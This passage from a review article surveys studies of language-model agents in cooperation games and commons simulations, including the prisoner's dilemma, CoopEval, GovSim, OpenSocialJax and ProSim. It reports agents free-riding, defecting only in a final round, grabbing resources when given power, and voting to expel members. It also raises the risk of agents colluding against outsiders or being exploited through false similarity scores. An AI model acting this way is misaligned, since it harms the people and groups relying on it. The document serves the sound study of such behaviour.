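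Fontana and colleagues ran games of 100 rounds against partners who cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time unless the partner always cooperated, and then it almost always did too. Llama 2 almost never cooperated with partners who cooperated up to 40% of the time, but its cooperation rose steeply once the partner's rate passed about 60%. GPT-3.5's cooperation changed more gradually, and it did not cooperate fully even with a partner who always did.

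All three models, including Llama 3, usually avoided defecting first, so a friendly opening is little evidence of how a model will play the other 99 rounds. The test is also limited because random partners do not react to the model's moves. Cooperating cannot make them cooperate more, and constant defection always scores highest. The models were prompted to score as many points as possible, but a model without evidence that its partner was random could still reasonably have cooperated to encourage cooperation in return.

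The results also depended on how much of the game's history the prompt contained. Against a partner who always defected, Llama 2 learned to defect within about ten rounds. It kept defecting when its prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but drifted back to full cooperation after round 50 when the prompt contained the whole history. Fontana and colleagues suggest that it struggled to use the long prompt and had a general preference for positive options, so its return to cooperation may not show forgiveness.

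More recent models differ just as much. Affonso tested 25 of them in ten-round games against one another and scripted strategies. Their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6's average depends heavily on its partners, because it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected.

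The last round separates the models further. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, which is how a player would behave if it cooperated only to protect its reputation. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar games. That could reflect a preference for cooperating, but Affonso could not rule out that the model fails to apply backward induction.

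### Four dilemmas and four mechanisms

*CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, compares repetition with three other mechanisms, which are changes to a game's rules that let selfish players reach a cooperative outcome. It uses the four social dilemmas below. The last column gives the smallest δ at which grim trigger sustains full cooperation, calculated from each game's payoffs.

| Game | Choice | Payoff if all defect | Payoff if all cooperate | Smallest δ |
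|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Public goods game, three players | Pay 1 into a shared pool or keep it | 1 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Traveller's dilemma | Name a number from 2 to 5 | 2 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Trust game | Investor: invest $4 more or keep it. Partner: share the proceeds or keep them | 4 | 10 | 0.63 |

In the public goods game, three players contribute to a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally among them, regardless of who contributed. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, with a bonus of 2 for the player who named it and a penalty of 2 for the other. A player who names 4 when the other names 5 therefore receives 6, so each has a reason to undercut the other until both name 2. In this version of the trust game, both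 players decide at the same time, so the partner can't respond to the investor's generosity.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Tewolde and colleagues ran almost every match-up three times. They labelled the actions neutrally and left out the games' names to discourage textbook answers. This did not always work. In one reply, Gemini identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" before calculating that defection was dominant.

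In the repeated games, the same players met again with probability δ = 0.8 and saw what everyone had done in the previous three rounds. Even this short memory makes punishment effective. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in each of at least three later rounds. Weighted by the chance that each round happens, these losses total at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95.

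The researchers ran 15 rounds every time to avoid random differences in length, and weighted later rounds less, in line with δ. They still told the models there was an 80% chance of another round, so the models had no known last round to exploit.

In the reputation games, players met new partners each round and saw records of those partners' past behaviour, so a player who mistreated one partner could lose the cooperation of the next. The simpler variant showed only the partner's own recent games. The fuller variant also showed the records of the players that partner had faced. In theory, this extra information matters because it lets players distinguish a partner who defected against an innocent player from one who was punishing a defector.

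Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party whose plan everyone knows. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. When one player delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by not delegating. A mediator that always cooperated would not work, because a player who did not delegate could defect against it and earn 3.

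Contracts attach payments to actions. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2 instead of 0. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each still earns 1. Whatever the partner does, a player now earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation is the dominant strategy. Any payment above 1 has this effect.

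The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model made a proposal, all players voted for the proposals they approved of, and the researchers implemented the winning proposal. A contract also needed every player's signature.

### How much each mechanism helped

Payoffs in the four games are on different scales, so Tewolde and colleagues converted them with the formula

score = (payoff − payoff if all defect) / (payoff if all cooperate − payoff if all defect)

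A score of 0 means the players did as well as if everyone had defected, and 1 means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the average payoff was 1.77, which gives (1.77 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0.77. The table applies the formula to the average payoffs in each game.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
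|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The models without reasoning defected as consistently as the others, so reasoning alone does not explain the low scores.

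Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller reputation system, mediation and contracts can each sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, along with any other outcome that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Where the mechanism depends on future rounds, δ must be high enough. The large differences between the scores therefore come from how the models used the mechanisms.

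Contracts worked best partly because one good proposal was enough for the whole group and the right choice was obvious once everyone had signed. Mediation worked less well because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate.

Reputation was the least effective. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two versions of Gemini defected or undercut 50% to 100% of the time in the first round. The fuller record lowered scores in all four games, although it contains the information needed for fair punishment. The researchers suspect that the models handled the long histories poorly.

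The models also did not respond to incentives as the theory predicts. The traveller's dilemma has the lowest minimum δ of the four games, so repetition should sustain cooperation most easily there, but the models scored only 0.36. They scored 0.89 in the trust game, which has the highest minimum. The games also differ in complexity and number of players, but Tewolde and colleagues found a similar mismatch with the theory when they varied δ within the prisoner's dilemma. Under the simpler reputation system, the score fell from 0.54 at δ = 0.7 to 0.32 at δ = 0.9, although a longer expected future should make cooperation more attractive. Under repetition, changing δ made little difference.

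All the tested values of δ were at least 0.7, well above the ½ that grim trigger needs to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A run at 0.3 would have been more informative, because if the models had cooperated just as much there, the prospect of future rounds could not have explained their cooperation.

A model's score measures its earnings, not its willingness to cooperate. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about 20% of the time. The other models took advantage of it, and its average score of −0.13 was the lowest of the six. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. That figure varied widely between repetitions, but the researchers also describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

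### Selection among the models

People who use agents may replace a model that earns little with one that earns more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology in which types that do well become more common. Each model began with an equal share of the population. If *x*ᵢ is the share of model *i* and *f*ᵢ is its average payoff against the current population, its next share is

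*x*ᵢ′ = *x*ᵢ exp(0.1 *f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *x*ⱼ exp(0.1 *f*ⱼ)

After 1,000 such steps, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 without a mechanism. It rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition, from 0.70 to 1.00 with mediation and from 0.80 to 1.00 with contracts. The method does not work for reputation, where partners change every round.

A population with two types shows why the direction differs. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects earns 1 more than a player who always cooperates, whatever the mix of the population. The ratio of cooperators to defectors therefore shrinks by almost 10% at every step. Eventually there is hardly anyone left to exploit, so the defectors earn less too.

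Now suppose the game repeats with δ = 0.8 and the cooperators use grim trigger. The table shows the average payoffs per round, weighted by the chance that each round takes place.

| | Against grim trigger | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| **Constant defection** | 1.4 | 1.0 |

If half the population uses grim trigger, its users earn 1.4 on average and the defectors earn 1.2. Grim trigger's share then grows, which increases its advantage. But if fewer than a quarter of players use it, they meet each other too rarely and the defectors take over. Selection therefore favours cooperation only if enough players already cooperate conditionally. Tewolde and colleagues report results only for equal starting shares.

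Selection can also reverse a model's ranking. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest payoff in the starting population and the second-lowest at the end. The simulation changed only how common each model was, using payoffs from games the models had already played, so the models did not learn.

### Self-interest under good rules

*CoopEval* can show only a limited amount about prosocial behaviour because every prompt told the model that its objective was to "maximize your total points". A model that defected without a mechanism was therefore following its instructions. When cooperation rose under repetition or contracts, only the rules had changed. The scores show whether the rules reward cooperation with more points and whether the models recognise this, but they provide little evidence about concern for others.

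The models' written reasons are unreliable evidence, but they fit this reading and don't support a more generous one. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort the reasons into 15 categories. Under every mechanism, the most common were maximising the model's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy.

Even cooperation that lowered a model's score could be a mistake. GPT-4o sometimes identified the dominant action correctly but then chose at random to stay unpredictable, so a count of cooperative choices would have made it look generous.

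Cooperation from self-interest is still useful. Someone who runs a marketplace can set its rules but can't choose the values of every agent that trades there, and Tewolde and colleagues designed their test with such people in mind. But an agent that cooperates because a contract makes it profitable may stop when the contract ends. It may also collude with other agents at the expense of outsiders, a risk the researchers warn about.

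### Telling agents how similar they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tried to produce cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma without future rounds or payments. They told each model how similar its partner was to it, from 0% to 100%. They wanted to know whether models would take into account that two agents running on the same model may well make the same choice.

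Suppose a player expects its partner to defect if it defects, and to cooperate with probability *b* if it cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2*b* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is better if *b* exceeds ½. This argument is controversial. It holds under evidential decision theory, where a player's own choice is evidence about what a similar partner will do. It fails under causal decision theory because the player's choice doesn't affect the partner's, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the partner does.

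Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and cooperated fully at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but less at higher levels and never at 100%. GPT-4o chose roughly at random at every level. The models again justified their choices mainly by their own payoff and rarely mentioned the common good.

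Many models did not check whether the similarity score meant anything. Kundu and colleagues told five of them which test the score came from, but the choice of test had little effect. In some runs the supposed test was just coin tosses or die rolls, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to these scores much as they did to the others. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly treated them as noise, but sometimes cooperated when the meaningless score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated in some runs where the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable.

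The researchers then calculated real similarity scores by comparing the models' answers on existing benchmarks. When the scores came from moral choices, the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma was 1.73, or 0.73 on the scale from 0 to 1. When they came from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which the models' answers differed more, the average payoff was 1.02. It rose to 1.62 when the models judged similarity themselves from each other's answers and explanations on that exam, because they overestimated how alike their answers were and so cooperated more.

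Kundu and colleagues rank similarity based on moral choices or personality second among the mechanisms, just above mediation, but they compare results from the prisoner's dilemma alone with *CoopEval*'s averages across four games. Two of those games, the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, had lower scores than the prisoner's dilemma under most mechanisms. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition scored 0.77, mediation 0.83 and contracts 0.84, so similarity, at 0.73, would rank fourth. The two studies also used different models, which makes any ranking approximate.

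Similarity signals worked poorly in the public goods game, where each player has more than one partner. They also create a security problem, because anyone who can send a model a false similarity score may be able to get it to cooperate and then defect against it.

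## Groups that share a resource or a public good

It is harder to tell who caused a bad result in a group of five than in a two-player game, because one agent may have taken a lot or several may each have taken slightly too much. Punishing the culprit is also harder, because an agent that stops cooperating in response hurts the members who behaved well. If the group shares a resource that renews itself, such as a fishery, the damage from each round carries over into the next.

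*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) divides group dilemmas into two kinds. In a public goods dilemma, as in *CoopEval*'s three-player game, each member must give something up to provide a resource that everyone shares. In a commons dilemma, each member is tempted to take from a shared stock, which depletes it, as when anglers overfish a lake. Researchers have also built variants in which members can give up some of their own payoff to punish free-riders, or must jointly reach a target to avert a loss.

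### One greedy agent in a fishery

The best-known commons test for language models is the Governance of the Commons Simulation, or GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, and the fish that remain then double, up to the limit of 100. If the lake holds *h* tonnes and the agents catch *H* in total, next month's stock is

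*h*′ = min(100, 2(*h* − *H*))

The stock does not shrink as long as 2(*h* − *H*) ≥ *h*, so the agents can take up to half of it. From a full lake, they can take 50 tonnes every month, or 10 tonnes each. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, the fishery collapses permanently.

Suppose four agents take 10 tonnes a month and the fifth takes 15.

| Month | Stock at the start | Total catch | Fish left | Stock next month |
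|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

An excess of only 5 tonnes a month empties the lake in the fourth month. The shortfall from a full lake grows from 10 to 30 to 70 tonnes, because each new shortfall is twice the sum of the previous one and the 5-tonne excess. From the second month on, the four moderate agents are overfishing too, since a stock of 90 tonnes supports a catch of only 9 tonnes each. An observer who saw only the third month would count five overfishers and could not tell which one started the decline.

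A single large catch can do the same damage. If the fifth agent takes 30 tonnes once, the next month starts with 60. If everyone then returns to the old limit of 10 tonnes each, only 10 tonnes remain. These double to 20, and the next month's fishing empties the lake. To refill the lake at once, the five agents must catch no more than 10 tonnes in total, or 2 each. This saves the lake but leaves the greedy agent better off, with 32 tonnes over the two months against 12 for each of the others. Each agent would have caught 20 if all five had kept to the limit.

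### What GovSim measured

GovSim normally uses self-play. After each harvest the agents learn what everyone caught and can discuss it freely. A run lasts up to 12 months. Survival time is the number of months before the resource collapses, and the survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12. Two other scenarios, about shepherds on a shared pasture and factory owners on a shared river, use the same arithmetic.

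Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, running each story five times. GPT-4o did best, with a survival rate of 53.3% and an average survival time of 9.3 months. Claude 3 Opus reached 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo 40%, but most of the others used up the resource within a month or two. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The follow-up experiments are more useful because they help to explain why groups failed.

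When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion between agents for the four models with the highest survival rates, overuse of the shared resource rose by 22%. When they introduced the question "What if everybody does that?", a form of moral reasoning that people use in such dilemmas, average survival time rose by four months.

This second result is weaker evidence about morality than it seems. The sentence that agents received said that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, and it stated the amount. It therefore gave agents the sustainable limit as well as a moral reminder. A replication by Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, suggests that stating the limit mattered. With the added sentence, GPT-4o-mini's survival time in the fishery rose from one month to 12, which either the reminder or the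 limit could explain. But GPT-4o's agents, which already survived all 12 months without the sentence, caught more fish with it. Each agent's total rose from 71 tonnes to 116, out of a possible 120. A reminder to think of others is unlikely to make agents take more, whereas knowing the limit lets cautious agents fish right up to it.

Piatti and colleagues also gave the models short tests of the skills involved, such as predicting next month's stock or choosing a sustainable catch. Scores on these tests accounted for 69% to 92% of the differences in survival time between models. This makes greed a less convincing explanation for the collapses, but it doesn't prove that poor arithmetic caused them, because larger models tend to be better at everything.

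### New stories, partners and roles

Changing the story can change the result even if the numbers stay the same. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fishery with a shared house where rubbish piles up unless somebody takes it out. Of the 11 models tested in both versions, three survived every run in the fishery and eight did so in the house. Agents in the house also discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. The researchers suggest that the models show loss aversion or have picked up human habits of sharing chores. Either way, the fishery score does not measure a general willingness to look after shared things.

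Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps in a more recent model. In *Theory of Scene*, they ran Qwen3.5-35B through GovSim 50 times per story, without discussion between agents. Groups lasted an average of 5.6 rounds as fishers, 2.6 as shepherds and 1.4 as factory owners. Piatti and colleagues had seen a milder version of this pattern, and suggested that the fishery is easier because agents only have to track fish, not both sheep and grass. Yuan and colleagues also tried a prompt that had each agent first work out how the group should divide the resource. The average across the three stories rose from 3.2 rounds to 10.2, which suggests that many collapses were failures of coordination.

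Partners matter as well. Curvo and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini, which overfishes, with models whose own groups had survived every run.

| Group | Average months survived |
|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 |

In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tonnes agreed to keep to 10 after a DeepSeek agent warned that the lake would not recover. But agents can talk only after the first harvest, and with three overfishers the lake had already collapsed by then. The last row shows that success in self-play may not carry over to mixed groups. GPT-4-turbo had a perfect record with its own copies, but four copies grouped with one overfisher could not keep the lake from collapsing.

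Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, varied the agents' powers. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 that doubles after each round. Taking $3 earns the taker 1 point, while leaving it in the pool earns each of the four 0.75 points. When all four had equal powers, GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 survived all five runs. Borah then made one agent a king, who acts last, sees what the others took and can take everything that remains. GPT-4o still survived all five runs, but o3 survived only two, and GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 survived none. In the runs that GPT-4o and o3 survived, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, much as Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma.

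### Elected leaders and written laws

Human communities often protect shared resources with leaders and rules, and two recent extensions of GovSim let agents do the same. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested groups of eight or 20 agents over six cycles. The remaining stock grew by a random factor between 1 and 3 each cycle, so no fixed catch was always safe. Four candidates proposed policies and the other agents voted. The winner's policy guided the next harvest, but every agent still decided its own catch.

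Groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders and survived 128.6% longer. But the researchers had given the candidates personalities that ranged from altruistic to competitive, while the leaderless groups had only neutral agents. Part of the gain may come from adding agents instructed to care about the group, whom GPT-4o voters tended to elect.

In GPT-4o groups of eight whose prompts encouraged honesty, the resource lasted 5.8 cycles on average under a fixed leader who valued the group's catch, compared with 4.5 under elected leaders and 1.9 with no leader. Groups with that fixed leader also had a larger and more equal catch. Under a fixed competitive leader, the resource lasted only 1.1 cycles, but elections let a group avoid or replace such a leader, which matters when nobody knows the candidates' characters in advance.

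Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents write laws as short computer programs. A checker tests each proposal and shows the voters its effects. If a majority approves, the program runs every round and can cap catches, move money or expel a member. Each agent needs 7 tonnes of fish a round to survive. A full lake of 100 tonnes yields 50, more than the 35 that five agents need. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it holds only 56 tonnes and yields 28, enough for only four agents.

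Rehm ran eight models five times each and counted how often a group reached round 12 without anyone starving. With plenty of fish, laws raised this rate from 52.5% to 75.0%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version, the rate went from 0% without laws to 2.5% with them. Agents often proposed expelling somebody, but when the checker's preview named the agent to be expelled, only 1.6% of these laws passed.

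These results show a problem with using survival to measure prosocial behaviour, because groups can survive by expelling members as well as by sharing. Rehm's main measure counts a run as a success even if the group expels a member, as long as nobody else starves. When the agents had extended reasoning in the harshest version, 27.5% of runs succeeded, and all eleven successes involved reducing the membership. When they instead started with a treasury of 100 tonnes to share out, the success rate was again 27.5%, but ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The vote was also easy to sway. When Rehm replayed one expulsion law, 8.3% of voters approved it if the preview named the victim, compared with 54.7% if the expulsion would take effect only in a later round.

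### From Melting Pot to OpenSocialJax

Agents in GovSim interact only through numbers and conversation, whereas an older line of research puts agents on a map, where cooperation takes time and movement. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses more than 80 scenarios to test whether programs that learn by trial and error can cope with unfamiliar partners and situations. *SocialJax* (2025) provides nine environments of this kind that run quickly on graphics chips. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024) tested language models in one of Melting Pot's games by describing the map to them in words.

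In Clean Up, a public-good game, apples grow only while a shared river is clean enough, and an agent that cleans the river has less time to pick apples. In Commons Harvest, a shared-resource game, an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, so a group that strips a patch bare gets nothing more from it.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, added hidden rules to both games. In their version of Clean Up, an agent makes a cleaning tool by picking up two basic tools in the right order. There are four basic tools and so 16 ordered pairs, of which seven do something. Five pairs each clear light waste of one colour, one turns dark waste medium, and one turns medium waste light. The first effect can belong to any of the 16 pairs, the second to any of the remaining 15, and so on, which gives

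16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 = 57,657,600 possible sets of rules.

In their version of Commons Harvest, apples come in five colours and three stages of ripeness. Players aren't told how the stages of each colour rank by reward or by speed of regrowth. Each ranking has six possible orders, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations per colour and 36⁵ = 60,466,176 across all five colours.

Five agents play each game. They see only part of the map and cannot talk to one another. They learn from the prompt how each dilemma works and that only their own apples or points count for them. An episode has five trials of up to 400 steps each, all with the same map and rules. From one trial to the next, each agent keeps a record of what its actions did and a short list of lessons it has written for itself. Guo and colleagues tested eight models on three random seeds per game, where each seed fixes one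 map and one set of rules.

### Measuring who cleans and how long the orchard lasts

For Clean Up, Guo and colleagues report the effective number of cleaners,

*N* = 1/Σ*s*ᵢ²

where *s*ᵢ is agent *i*'s share of all the waste tiles that the team clears. Suppose a team clears 100 tiles. If each agent clears 20, every share is 0.2, the squares add up to 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, and *N* is 5. If one agent clears 60 and the others clear 10 each, the squares add up to 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.4, and *N* is 2.5. If one agent does everything, *N* is 1.

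This number measures how evenly a team shares the work, not how much it does. Five agents that clear one tile each score 5, even though the river stays dirty. A low score could mean either that most agents are free-riding or that they have divided the work sensibly. Guo and colleagues therefore also look at the total number of tiles cleared.

The two measures together can still miss some of the work, because they count only tiles that an agent turns into water. In one trial, a GPT-6-Sol agent recorded seeing one teammate lighten four dark tiles, another lighten 11 medium ones and a third clear 12 light ones. Based on those sightings alone, *N* would be 1, although three agents had worked on the river.

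The main measure in Commons Harvest is orchard lifetime, the step at which an agent eats the last apple. No apples can grow back after that, so if an agent eats the last one at step 100, the team has nothing to pick for the remaining 300 steps.

### Teams of one model

In Clean Up, almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first, since agents no longer had to search for working tools. Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most, and its earnings stayed at the higher level. Several other models' earnings peaked in the second trial and then declined.

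The effective number of cleaners fell over the five trials for nearly every model. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept clearing many tiles, and their earnings held steady or rose, which fits a division of labour. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleared fewer tiles in later trials and also earned less, which fits free-riding. Their notes support this reading. One GPT-6-Luna agent ate 39 apples without cleaning and concluded that it could rely on the others, while a teammate in the same trial cleared 49 tiles and ate nothing.

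In Commons Harvest, no team kept the orchard alive for a full trial. Most teams stripped it early every time and earned little more than a simple program that eats apples as soon as it can. Claude's teams made it last much longer, because the agents worked out that they should leave some apples so that more would grow. Their orchards lasted longest in the second trial and died sooner in later ones. From the third trial on, almost all of Claude's agents concluded that saving apples was not worthwhile because others would take them, even though the others were copies of the same model.

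Claude's higher earnings are not simply a reward for restraint, as these figures from Guo and colleagues show.

| Model | Payoffs known by the end | Apples eaten at the best-paying stage | Points per apple | Points per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 |

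Claude's agents ate roughly 16 apples each (points per agent divided by points per apple), compared with about 14 for the other three models. Most of Claude's lead over DeepSeek and Qwen therefore came from eating apples at the right stage. DeepSeek's agents knew just as many of the payoffs but used them less. They also ran without extended reasoning, which explains part of the gap.

### One cooperator among four other models

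Guo and colleagues then put Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash in one team. In Clean Up, Claude kept cleaning and did a growing share of the work, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. But Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

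In Commons Harvest, Claude could not keep the mixed team from stripping the orchard about as fast as the other models' own teams did, and its earnings fell to those teams' level. Claude still picked apples at their most valuable stage but stopped leaving any to regrow. After one trial, its agent wrote, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast."

The two games differ in what one agent can achieve alone. A clean stretch of river helps everyone, and the others cannot use it up by picking apples, whereas the next agent that walks past can take an apple left on the tree. The others can also undo one agent's restraint in the fishery. If four agents take 20 tonnes each and the fifth takes nothing, the stock still falls from 100 to 40, and the four can empty the lake the following month. In GovSim the fifth agent could at least try to talk them out of it, as DeepSeek did with GPT-4o-mini,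 but agents in OpenSocialJax cannot.

Claude's cleaning was less clearly a sacrifice. To check that their games were real dilemmas, Guo and colleagues ran teams of GPT-6-Luna in which some agents were told to care about the group and the rest only about themselves. In Commons Harvest, the selfish agents always earned more. In Clean Up, a single cooperator among four selfish agents earned more than agents in an entirely selfish team, because no apples grow unless someone cleans. A selfish agent may therefore have good reason to clean when its teammates do too little. Claude earned less in the mixed team than in its own, but its cleaning was a sacrifice only if it would have earned more in the mixed team by stopping, and none of the experiments tested that.

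### How much hidden rules improve the test

Hidden rules deal well with the complaint that a model may remember the standard answer to a fixed scenario such as the prisoner's dilemma, because it can't have memorised which pair of tools removes green waste on a map it has never seen. Repeated trials also revealed changes that a single trial would have missed, such as the spread of free-riding after the agents had learned the rules.

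The games vary less than the tens of millions of rule sets suggest. Each model played under only three rule sets per game, too few to show how much its behaviour depends on the rules. Most of the variation in Clean Up also leaves the dilemma unchanged, since swapping the recipes for two tools changes what agents have to learn but not what they gain by free-riding. The rules of Commons Harvest vary the temptation a little more. For any given colour, there is a one-in-three chance that the apples with the highest reward are also the slowest to grow back. But the team size, the ban on talking and the instruction about whose apples count stay the same throughout, and the GovSim experiments suggest that changes to partners, roles and communication can matter a great deal.

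Hiding the rules also makes it harder to tell whether agents are unable or unwilling to contribute. In the first trial, teams of Qwen3.5-4B needed an average of 324 of the 400 steps to clear their first tile. Counting only cleared tiles would have made all five agents on a team look like free-riders, although these teams cleaned more in later trials as they learned the recipes. Giving some teams the recipes at the start would help to separate the two explanations, but Guo and colleagues did not include such a condition.

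Some agents that don't clean could be free-riding or could be making a reasonable decision to leave the job to agents with better tools. The GPT-6-Sol agent that watched its three teammates work on the river had tested several tools in the first trial without clearing anything. By the third trial it knew one working pair, which only lightens dark waste, and it recommended in its notes that it let the others clean while it harvested. It had still cleared no tiles by then.

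## Written scenarios, role play and simulated societies

Games and simulated fisheries record an agent's treatment of others as moves and numbers. Most everyday helping, such as lending a neighbour a camera or assisting a colleague who has fallen behind on a project, has no payoff table. Tests that describe such situations in words can cover many more kinds of behaviour, but somebody has to write the situations and decide what counts as behaving well. The main formats differ in who does each of these tasks.

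| Format | Who writes the situation | What the agent returns | Who or what scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated scenario | Researchers | A number on a scale | The number is the score |
| Branching script | Screenwriters or game authors | A choice between written options | Labels on the options or endings |
| Role play | Researchers, often with a language model's help | Free conversation | Usually an LLM judge |
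| Simulated town | Researchers set the rules and agents create the events | Actions such as paying, voting or stealing | Counts from a log, sometimes with an LLM judge |

### ProSim's six everyday scenarios

ProSim, a simulation framework from Tsinghua University, relies mainly on rated scenarios. The preprint described earlier compared the agents with 54 people. The final version for the AI conference AAAI, *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared 104 agents with 104 people.

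Each agent's prompt contains a profile with an age, income and occupation, along with scores for traits such as empathy and extraversion. The agent then reads six situations and rates its willingness to act in each on a 7-point scale:

- Volunteering: spending several hours at the weekend cleaning public spaces or helping older people.
- Helping: taking a homeless person to a shelter, which costs about an hour, when it is unclear whether the person really needs help.
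- Donating: giving money for the education of disadvantaged children.
- Cooperation: helping an acquaintance with a difficult project despite having other work to do.
- Recycling: sorting household waste and carrying it to a special bin down the street.
- Sharing: lending a cherished possession, such as a camera, at some risk of damage.

| | Average willingness | Correlation with people's ratings across the six scenarios |
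|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.88 | 0.92 |
| People | 4.23 | |
| GPT-4o | 4.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.11 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.86 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.76 | 0.85 |

All five models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The correlation measures whether a model is more willing to help in the same scenarios as people are, not whether it is equally willing overall. GPT-3.5, for example, has a high correlation although it rates its willingness well above the human average. Each correlation is calculated from only six pairs of averages, and DeepSeek's is not statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless chose DeepSeek and GPT-4o for closer study as the two models most like people. They also report that every model averaged above the midpoint of the scale, but if the scale runs from 1 to 7, DeepSeek and Llama are below the midpoint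 of 4.

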